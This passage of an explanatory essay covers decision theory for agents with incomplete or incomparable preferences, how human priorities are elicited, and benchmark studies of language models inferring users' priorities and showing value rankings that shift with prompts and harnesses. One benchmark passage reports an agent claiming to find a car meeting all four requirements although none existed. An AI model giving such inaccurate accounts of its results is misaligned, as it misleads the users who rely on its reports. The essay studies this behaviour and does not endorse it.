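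Levi's rule can permit a plan that is plainly worse than another. If the operators also allow *w* = 1, coverage gets no weight, so a plan with a 50-centimetre core and 20% coverage ties for best with one that has the same core and 80% coverage, and the rule permits both. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies the preferences that can be represented by a set of functions that each preserve the agent's strict preferences, which prevents such ties.

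### Trading in circles without a preference

Agents with complete preferences lose money if they prefer in a circle, like the stamp collector. Agents with incomplete preferences can lose money with no circle at all. Suppose an agent has no preference between X and Y, or between X and Y+, but prefers Y+ to Y and would pay ten cents for the difference. Bales and colleagues assume that it may take any option that no available option beats:

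1. The agent has X and swaps it for Y, which is allowed because it doesn't prefer X.
2. It pays ten cents to swap Y for Y+.
3. It swaps Y+ for X, which is again allowed.
4. It is back where it started, ten cents poorer, and the trades can begin again.

Unlike the stamp collector, who wanted every swap she made, this agent is free to refuse the first and third swaps, so the argument shows only that it might lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* still concludes that there is a compelling money-pump argument for complete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that no theorem by itself forbids incomplete preferences. A money-pump argument also has to assume something about how the agent will choose, and the reply describes one such assumption as crucial and likely false.

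The agent can protect itself by remembering the options it has turned down and never taking one that is worse than any of them. After the second trade, it has Y+ and has paid ten cents. Swapping back would leave it with X and ten cents less than at the start, which is worse than the X it gave up, so it refuses.

A case of Broome's shows that this rule needs an exception. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could stay with his mother or leave for Britain to join the Free French Forces. Suppose leaving is clearly better, but the student mistakenly turns down a safe route. The next day he can still leave by a more dangerous route, which is worse than the safe one but better than staying. He should take it, so the rule should apply only when the agent doesn't prefer the new option to what it has now.

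An agent with such a rule still has incomplete preferences, even though its past choices narrow its later ones. It was free to go either way at the first choice, and another agent with the same preferences could have gone the other way and faced different limits on its later choices.

Whether an agent *must* follow such a rule depends partly on what makes the choice hard. Suppose staying is incomparable with both the safe route and the dangerous one. On Monday the student turns down the safe route and stays, and on Tuesday he leaves by the dangerous route. Each choice looks permissible, but he ends up with a worse option than the safe route he turned down.

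Broome argues that if the difficulty is vagueness, the student has gone wrong by choosing a worse option at least once, though there may be no answer to which day he did so. On any precise meaning of "better", either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. Chang thinks he may have done nothing wrong, because people are free to change direction in hard choices, even when they lose something by doing so. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* also argues that the difference between incomplete and indeterminate preferences is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

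Chang has a point about people, who would lead narrow lives if every past decision bound them. But wanting to change direction is a reason for the second choice, and the student could act on it without denying that he has lost something. An agent whose objectives have not changed gains nothing from the loss, so it should follow the rule.

### Two closed boxes

Incomparable outcomes cause a different problem when the agent doesn't know which outcome it will get. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* explains Caspar Hare's puzzle of *opaque sweetening*. Someone cannot compare a skiing holiday with a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either one doesn't change that. A fair coin toss determined which of two closed boxes holds which holiday, and the larger box also holds $20.

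| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | skiing and $20 | beach and $20 |
| Regular | beach | skiing |

Must this person take the larger box? It seems better because each box offers an equal chance of each holiday and the larger one adds $20. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the person doesn't prefer the larger box's contents to the smaller one's. If it landed heads, for example, the larger box holds skiing with $20 and the smaller one holds the beach, and these are incomparable.

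Four principles produce the conflict:

- Neutrality: if two options offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent must be indifferent between them.
- Strict dominance: if one option is better however things turn out, the agent must prefer it.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it must prefer X to Z.
- Never worse: if X is not worse than Y however things turn out, the agent does not have to prefer Y.

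Neutrality implies that the larger box without the $20 is exactly as good as the regular box. Strict dominance implies that adding the $20 improves the larger box. Sensitivity to sweetening then implies that the larger box with the $20 is better than the regular one. But the regular box is never worse, so the last principle implies that nobody has to prefer the larger one.

Hare leans towards neutrality and gives up "never worse". He argues that the $20 is a reason to take the larger box, and that every reason to take the regular box applies equally to the larger one. Bales and colleagues give up neutrality and keep a version of "never worse", which they call *Competitiveness*. One can argue in their favour that a person who knows the larger box doesn't hold anything they prefer cannot be obliged to want it.

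If we represent preferences by a set of utility functions, we have already accepted Hare's view, because this method evaluates gambles only by the probabilities of their outcomes, and every function in the set gives the larger box the higher expected utility. The strong order for Bob's robot bee would also put the larger box first. Repeated choices support Hare's view too. After hundreds of them, someone who always took the larger box would have had about the same mixture of holidays as someone who always took the other, but would have thousands of dollars more. This doesn't prove anything about a single choice, but it gives an agent that often faces such choices a good reason to compare probabilities.

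### Doody's theorem

Defenders of each view in this dispute think the other starts from a bad principle. Doody therefore replaces neutrality and "never worse" with conditions that he considers less controversial, and proves that they conflict too. As with Arrow's theorem, each condition looks harmless by itself. No decision theory that allows incomparable outcomes can satisfy all six:

- Never worse, likely better: if X is not worse than Y however things turn out, and has more than a 50% chance of being better, the agent does not have to prefer Y.
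- Orthogonal equipoise: suppose the agent can compare what X and Y would give it however things turn out. If the expected gain from having X instead of Y equals the expected loss, it must be indifferent between them.
- Weak dominance: if X is at least as good as Y however things turn out, and sometimes better, the agent must prefer X.
- Transitivity of preference.
- Transitivity of indifference.
- Sensitivity to sweetening.

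The proof first shows that the two boxes, without any money, are equally good. The regular box gives the beach holiday on heads and the skiing holiday on tails. If the skiing holiday is moved from tails to heads, the person gets both holidays on heads and nothing on tails. They can compare each outcome with the one it replaces, and the gain on heads equals the loss on tails if the value of each holiday doesn't depend on having the other. By orthogonal equipoise, they must be indifferent to the move. For the same reason, they must be indifferent to then moving the beach holiday from heads to tails. This second move produces the larger box without its money, so by transitivity of indifference the two boxes are equally good.

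Next, roll a die and consider four options. The person is neutral about risk with small sums of money.

| Option | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | larger box and $17.50 | larger box and $17.50 |
| Sure | regular box and $17 | regular box and $17 |
| Draw | regular box | regular box and $20.25 |
| Roll | regular box | larger box and $20 |

1. The fee option is better than the sure one, because the boxes are equally good and it includes 50 cents more.
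2. The sure option is better than the draw, because a 5/6 chance of $20.25 is worth only about $16.88.
3. The draw is better than the roll. They are the same if the die shows 1. Otherwise the boxes are equally good and the draw includes 25 cents more.
4. By transitivity of preference, the fee option must be better than the roll.

But if the die shows 2 to 6, the roll gives the same box as the fee option and $2.50 more. If it shows 1, the two options give different holidays, which the person cannot compare even with the $17.50. The roll is therefore never worse than the fee option and has a 5/6 chance of being better. "Never worse, likely better" then implies that nobody has to prefer the fee option, which contradicts the fourth step.

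Doody thinks that those who evaluate options only by the probabilities of their outcomes, as Hare does, must give up the principle "never worse, likely better" and explain why it seems right. Those who compare outcomes case by case, as Bales and colleagues do, should give up transitivity, which may expose them to money pumps.

Hare's side can point out that both options give an equal chance of each holiday, but the fee option comes with $17.50, compared with an average of about $16.67 for the roll. When the die shows 1, the roll costs the person $17.50 without making either holiday more likely. This doesn't count as a loss in the case-by-case comparison, because the holidays differ as well. The condition seems right because an option that is never worse and usually better is normally a safe choice. It fails here because "never worse" includes cases where the agent cannot compare the results.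 Giving up this condition is less damaging than giving up transitivity.

### What the agent can do

The simplest response is to pick one. Broome points out that an agent can rationally choose an option without thinking it better than the others, and that Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good piles of hay, was irrational. So the operators can send the rover to the rim. They should pick only from options that are best on some permissible weighing, and stick to their choice unless they learn something new.

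Tossing a coin works just as well, and a divided team may find it easier to accept than a decision by one side. But the team should toss only once, because an agent that tosses again each time the question comes up can end up like Sartre's student.

If the operators merely don't know their own ranking, further questions may reveal it. If no ranking exists, learning more about the plans can still settle the choice. Staying is the better choice at every permissible weight for the rim, from 4.5 to 8, as long as the chance of firm sand is below 62.5%. The operators may therefore make more progress by studying the sand than by arguing about the rim's weight. Levi similarly recommends that people who disagree start from what they share, suspend judgement on the rest and investigate it together. They may have to decide before they finish.

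The agent can also resolve a conflict by making its objectives more specific. The philosopher Henry Richardson defends this method, which he calls *specification*. Suppose Sartre's student wants to make sure his mother is cared for. If his aunt could move in with her, he could specify this objective as "make sure that my aunt lives with my mother", and then leave for Britain. Whatever meets the specific objective should also meet the original. Otherwise the agent could use specification to drop an inconvenient objective without admitting it. If the student's mother needed him in particular, his aunt's help would not be enough.

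Finally, the agent can commit to one of the options. Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing to some feature of it. Someone who commits to the independence of a design career may then have most reason to become a designer, and may also have reason to turn down a banking job the next day. Chang contrasts this with *drifting* into an option, which is permissible but creates no such reason.

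For the rover, a commitment to exploring craters could raise the lowest permissible weight of the rim from 4.5 to 5.5. {A, C} would then be worth at least 7.5 and would beat {B, C, D} on every weighing. The new range would also apply to later missions, unlike the result of a coin toss. But Broome points out that commitments must be weighed against each other and against everything else the agent values, so an agent that has made several may still face options it cannot compare.

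## How can a ranking be learned, and does it hold when objectives conflict?

So far the rover's operators have told it what matters to them. An agent that works for someone else first has to learn what matters to that person, and what it learns depends on how it asks.

### Choosing and matching

Suppose a country has about 600 road deaths a year and is considering two safety programmes. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 and cost $55 million. Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that about two thirds of people asked to choose between them picked X. They were apparently willing to spend an extra $43 million to prevent 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per death prevented.

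Other participants did a *matching* task, in which they saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. If the missing figure is the cost of X, anyone who prefers X at $55 million should write a number above $55 million. Only 4% of the answers fitted a preference for X.

People give the more important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match, which psychologists call the *prominence effect*. This is probably because people want to be able to justify their choices, and "it saves more lives" is an easy justification. Matching requires them to work out how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of the other.

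The effect also appears when the same people do both tasks. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, described two cancer treatments to a sample of 1,217 Swedish adults. One cost a million kronor per patient and 1% of patients died during it, while the other caused no deaths. Participants wrote down the cost that would make the safer treatment equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the two treatments at that cost. If they had been indifferent, about half should have picked the safer one, but 90% did. In a second scenario, where the risk was paralysis, 94% did. Among experts on setting health-care priorities, the figures were 81% and 86%.

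These percentages exclude the many participants who did not put a higher price on the safer treatment, which left only 660 members of the public in the cancer scenario. Some of those who remained may have named too low a price because seeing the figure of one million kronor lowered their answer. If so, their choices reflected what they wanted better than the prices they named. The experiment is strong evidence that the two methods disagree, but it doesn't show which one is more accurate.

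*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that scored better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged the strength of their preference, than when they matched options or named a price. Rating scales gave results in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the difference to the purpose of the task, arguing that people give that attribute more weight when they try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal.

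Suppose the rover's operators say that a 30-centimetre core with 20% coverage is as good as a 10-centimetre core with 65% coverage. On the scales used for swing weighting, this gives core length a weight of 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 × 0.75. But when the rover presents those two plans, the operators choose the longer core, and they hesitate only when the other plan's coverage reaches 80%, which gives core length a weight of 0.67.

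Core length ranks first either way, so an agent that needs only a ranking may not notice the difference. An agent that needs weights should ask both ways. If the answers differ, it can treat every weight between 0.6 and 0.67 as permissible and accept only comparisons that hold for all of them.

### Values people say they will not trade

Some people refuse to match at all. Persson and colleagues note that health can be a sacred value that people are reluctant to trade whatever the benefits. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call such values *protected*. An operator has a protected value if she says that no amount of data could make up for contaminating a site that might harbour life.

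A person who refuses to trade one objective for another may not give it strict priority, because a refusal can have other causes. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. Someone who expects to be judged like this has a reason not to answer questions about such trade-offs, whatever their ranking.

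Many of these refusals also weaken when the details change. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people stopped refusing when the harm was small and unlikely enough compared with the benefit, and that asking them to think of counterexamples made their refusals less absolute.

The rover's designers could therefore use Huemer's question about tiny risks and ask the operator whether she would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of contamination in return for completing every other task. If she would, they should give avoiding contamination a very large finite weight instead of strict priority.

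### Inferring priorities from a conversation

Few users will complete an interview like this before asking for help. In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) tested whether language models can instead infer from a conversation which requirement a customer would be most willing to give up.

In each of the 122 cases, a customer's search for a car returns no results. The make, body style, transmission and driven wheels are fixed. The customer also has two or four further requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy, and each has a hidden weight. GPT-5 turned these weights into a short first-person description of the customer. The agent has to find out the requirements by asking, notice that no car meets them all, drop the least important one and recommend the best car that remains.

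Kurmaz compared three ways of inferring importance:

- Local weighting: the agent asks about one requirement at a time and scores its importance from that answer alone.
- Global weighting: the agent waits until the conversation is over, then gives all the requirements weights that add up to 1.
- Pairwise ranking: the agent compares every pair of requirements, in both orders to reduce any bias towards the one it reads first, and ranks them by the number of comparisons they win.

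The clearest test is the set of cases with four requirements where dropping any one would produce a result. The four requirements form a minimal conflict, so only the customer's priorities can determine which to drop. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before any special training. The greedy method ignores priorities and drops whichever requirement leaves the fewest cars.

| Method | Dropped the right requirement | Recommended the right car |
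|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 55% | 47.5% |
| Global weighting | 40% | 25% |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5% | 10% |
| Greedy | 12.5% | 12.5% |

An agent that dropped a requirement at random would be right 25% of the time, so pairwise ranking did worse than guessing. This was partly because the agent missed or misunderstood some requirements. In 30% of the cases it found a car without dropping a requirement, although no car in the catalogue met all four. Kurmaz's summary states that all three methods beat the earlier ones, but these figures don't support that for pairwise ranking.

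After further training, Qwen3-8B recommended the right car in 48% of test cases with local weighting and dropped the right requirement in 56% with global weighting. These were the best scores on the two main measures. The test set contained only about 25 cases, so the gap between the methods is less impressive than it looks. Local weighting dropped the right requirement in 52% of cases, one fewer case than global weighting. Part of the training also taught the model to answer questions as the customer, so some of the improvement may come from clearer answers.

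Kurmaz tested only small models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct), so the results are weak evidence of what the leading models could do. Even a much better guess would be hard to justify while the customer is still in the conversation, because the agent could explain the conflict, as Eifler's program does, and ask which requirement to drop.

### When a question is unnecessary

Asking has drawbacks too, and some answers wouldn't change what the agent should do. Suppose the operators have given the crater rim a weight of 8 and the core a weight of 4. Of the photograph and the data relay, one has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, but the rover doesn't know which. With 10 units of energy, the best set is {A, C} if the photograph has the higher weight and {A, D} if the relay does, so the rover has to ask.

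Now suppose the rim has a weight of 5, the core has a weight of 4, and the other two objectives have weights of 3 and 2, again in an unknown order. The set {B, C, D} is worth 9 in either order, and no other attainable set is worth more than 8, so the rover can start drilling without knowing the operators' full ranking. If the operators insist on both the rim and the core, the rover has to propose giving up one of them, because neither an answer about the photograph nor a guess will help.

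*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (October 2026) tests models in these three situations by having them assign objects, schedule meetings, choose apartments and match people with partners. A model should act if it already knows enough, like the rover that can start drilling. If it doesn't, it should ask the question whose answer would determine what to do. If the request is impossible, it should propose the permitted change that gives up the least, along with an action that then works. The tasks come in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty, but only one task in each pair requires a question or a change.

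GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. It got both halves of a pair right 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. It failed on about 14% of those tasks and on less than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

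It is usually better for a model to ask an unnecessary question than to take an unjustified action, because the user can answer the question in a moment but may be unable to undo the action. But a rover that waits hours for a reply from Earth could lose the daylight it needs for driving if it asks an unnecessary question.

The instructions about the answer's format also changed the models' decisions. The researchers gave three models the same 2,160 tasks under three conditions: with the original wording, with an exact description of what the answer must contain, and with an added request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible objective. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

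| Model | Original wording | Exact format | Exact format and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7 | 90.6 | 94.2 |

Asking the models to work out the best action for each possibility helped, which is unsurprising because the request nearly spells out how to reach the right decision. Letting them pick from four complete answers raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, but Claude's score fell from 90.6% to 83.4% on the 1,080 tasks used for that comparison, and its unnecessary interventions nearly doubled.

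With the original wording, many answers had the right decision but unacceptable content. GPT-6 Astra identified all 720 impossible requests, but none of its proposed changes passed the full check because it never put the resulting action in the required place, which the original instructions hadn't always made clear. When the instructions gave the exact format, the share of its answers that were correct in every respect rose from 51% to 94%.

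### Learning from comparisons of whole sequences

Another way to learn priorities is to show someone two complete courses of events and ask which is better. This is useful when the order of events matters, as it does for Bob, who wants his robot bee to pollinate the tulips before the other flowers. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) uses the same garden to show how a program can learn a preference automaton. The program must learn both Bob's goals and how he ranks them.

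For each pair of sequences, Bob can say that he prefers one, that he is indifferent, or that he can't compare them. The program then proceeds roughly like this:

1. It works out from the answers which sequences share a rank and how the ranks are ordered, leaving some ranks incomparable.
2. It draws a tree with a separate state for every beginning of a sequence, such as "tulips" and "tulips, then daisies".
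3. It merges states wherever the comparisons allow, so that the diagram also covers sequences Bob has never seen.

The states "tulips, then daisies" and "tulips, then orchids" can merge, because Bob ranks both at the top and nothing the bee does next will change that. "Daisies" and "orchids" also share a rank, since Bob would be equally disappointed if the bee stopped at either, but they can't merge. If the bee visits the orchids next, it will have pollinated two types of flower if it was in the "daisies" state, but only one if it was in the "orchids" state. Merging every state that can merge leaves six states for Bob's garden.

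Rahmani and Fu prove that their method finds the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons form a *characteristic sample*, which roughly means that they include enough examples to separate every pair of states that must stay separate. Without that guarantee, finding a small automaton that fits the comparisons is hard, because deciding whether one exists with at most a given number of states is NP-complete.

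The proof also assumes that every answer reflects Bob's true preferences, but a person who compares dozens of sequences will make mistakes. If the sequences involve trade-offs, the prominence effect may influence the answers too, because each comparison is a choice. And a program can't easily tell from the answers alone whether it has a characteristic sample.

Letting people say "I can't compare these" is still an advantage. Rahmani and Fu point out that most methods for training AI systems on human comparisons assume that a single reward score ranks every outcome. If Bob had to choose between "only tulips" and "two types, tulips not first", such a method would record a preference that he doesn't have.

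### What language models put first

An agent built on a language model may also have priorities of its own, tending to favour some values over others when its instructions leave the choice open. Asking the model is the easiest way to identify these priorities, but its answer may not predict what it does.

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, found signs of this in eight models that are now old. When the models picked the five most important values for responsible AI, they chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, and left out performance. When they rated the same values for particular uses, such as banking or music streaming, performance came first and safety second to last. Their priorities changed again when they ranked concrete software requirements. The researchers had selected these models because they gave the most consistent answers to repeated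 questions, so random variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model first filled in a standard questionnaire about the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. It then responded to conflicts between those values, such as whether a country should build a project that gives it control over a region but devastates the ecosystem downstream. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed each value from 1 to 6, and the researchers subtracted each model's average to show the values' relative priority.

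In the concrete conflicts, tradition rose by 0.78 points on average and benevolence (caring for people close to you) by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Self-direction rose by 0.65. Conformity fell by 0.99, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) fell by 0.53. A model that endorses equal treatment on a questionnaire may therefore give it less priority when it conflicts with another value.

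Zhang and colleagues then told the models that delay would be disastrous and that they had to sacrifice one of the two values. Security rose in all ten models. Tradition lost 0.54 points, most of what it had gained, and conformity regained 0.33.

The models also changed their priorities on request. They expressed a value more strongly when told to argue for its side than in a neutral answer, and less strongly when told to argue for the other side. This ordering held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max was told to treat one value as its supreme principle, that value came first every time, even if it had previously come last.

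When asked to evaluate each value in a negative light, all ten models remained neutral or favourable towards self-direction and universalism. Zhang and colleagues call these two values "comparatively protected", along with security and benevolence, which the models criticized more readily. The test measured whether a model would criticize a value, not whether it would trade it away, so it doesn't show that these values are like people's protected values. Most of the models gave self-direction lower priority under pressure.

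### The same model in different software

All of these were written answers. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested 14 models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. In each of 4,335 tasks, two values pull in different directions, and the instructions don't mention the conflict. Another language model scores the agent's actions for each value. The researchers then fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each value *v* a strength θ<sub>v</sub> such that

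probability that *v* prevails over *u* = θ<sub>v</sub> / (θ<sub>v</sub> + θ<sub>u</sub>).

Sorting the values by strength gives a ranking. The rankings were broadly similar across models from different companies. Among 14 everyday values, for example, privacy came last or second to last for every model, and family loyalty came first or second for ten of them.

They were less similar across *harnesses*, the programs that supply an agent's tools and manage its steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of Schwartz's ten values with a basic harness and second with one called OpenClaw. The same harness could also shift different models' scores in opposite directions. Codex, for instance, lowered GPT-5.4's score on closed-mindedness and raised Kimi K2.5's. Changing the harness moved the score by more than one point for three-quarters of the combinations of model and value that Dong and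 colleagues examined. Under the basic harness, average scores for the different model families were between 0.33 and 1.25 points apart, depending on the set of values.

Imposing a complete ranking was also difficult. The researchers gave three models a target order of five moral values that was as different as possible from the usual one. When given the order in a prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 values in exactly the right place, compared with one expected from a random order. When the instructions were stored as a *skill*, a file that the harness makes available to the agent, they put 3.7 in the right place, although this figure uses the best harness for each model. Compared with the results from Zhang's prompts, it seems much easier to make a model argue for one value than to make an agent follow a list of priorities.

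### Do forced choices reveal a stable ranking?

The two studies' results match on some broad points, such as a high priority for security and a low one for hedonism. They differ sharply on benevolence, which ranked third for GPT-5.2 and second for Qwen3-Max in Zhang's neutral conflicts but was usually near the bottom in Dong's tasks. The studies tested different models and situations, so either result could be right for its own setting.

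The rankings also contain less information than they appear to. Zhang's conflicts set power and achievement against benevolence and universalism, and the other six values against each other. No conflict compares power with security, so their relative position depends entirely on GPT-4o's scores. A Bradley–Terry model has a different weakness, because it produces strengths even when no ranking exists. Suppose honesty prevails over loyalty in two thirds of conflicts, loyalty over fairness in two thirds, and fairness over honesty in two thirds. With equal numbers of each conflict, the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair. These strengths don't show the cycle, and the same method would also have hidden the cycle in the choices of May's students.

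Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. A model that treats two values as incomparable still has to pick one, and if it always picks the one mentioned first, a test that presents them in only one order will seem to show a firm priority. Test designers can reduce this problem by repeating each conflict in both orders and allowing the answer "neither", as Rahmani and Fu do.

Even so, forced-choice tests measure something repeatable, at least within one format. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the pressure prompt for Qwen3-Max in three ways, from mild to severe, the shifts in priority were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. It is still unclear whether the result applies outside that format.

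Priorities can also change with circumstances while the underlying ranking stays stable. Wellman and Doyle's speaker wants a raincoat only in the rain, and an agent can reasonably care more about security in an emergency. The shifts under pressure could be similar, because the prompt changed what was at stake. The effects of the harness are harder to explain this way, since the task and the conflict were the same. A stable ranking should not have changed unless the harness included instructions that gave the model a reason to change.

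People don't pass this test perfectly either. The Swedish participants priced two treatments as equal, and then nearly all chose the same one. But someone who relies on an agent can test it in the conditions where it will work. The rover's operators can present their actual conflicts, such as the rim against the core and the relay, to the same model in the same harness, and repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes. Neither Zhang's study nor Dong's included GPT-6 or Claude 5 models, so their rankings are a poor guide to what the newest agents will put first.
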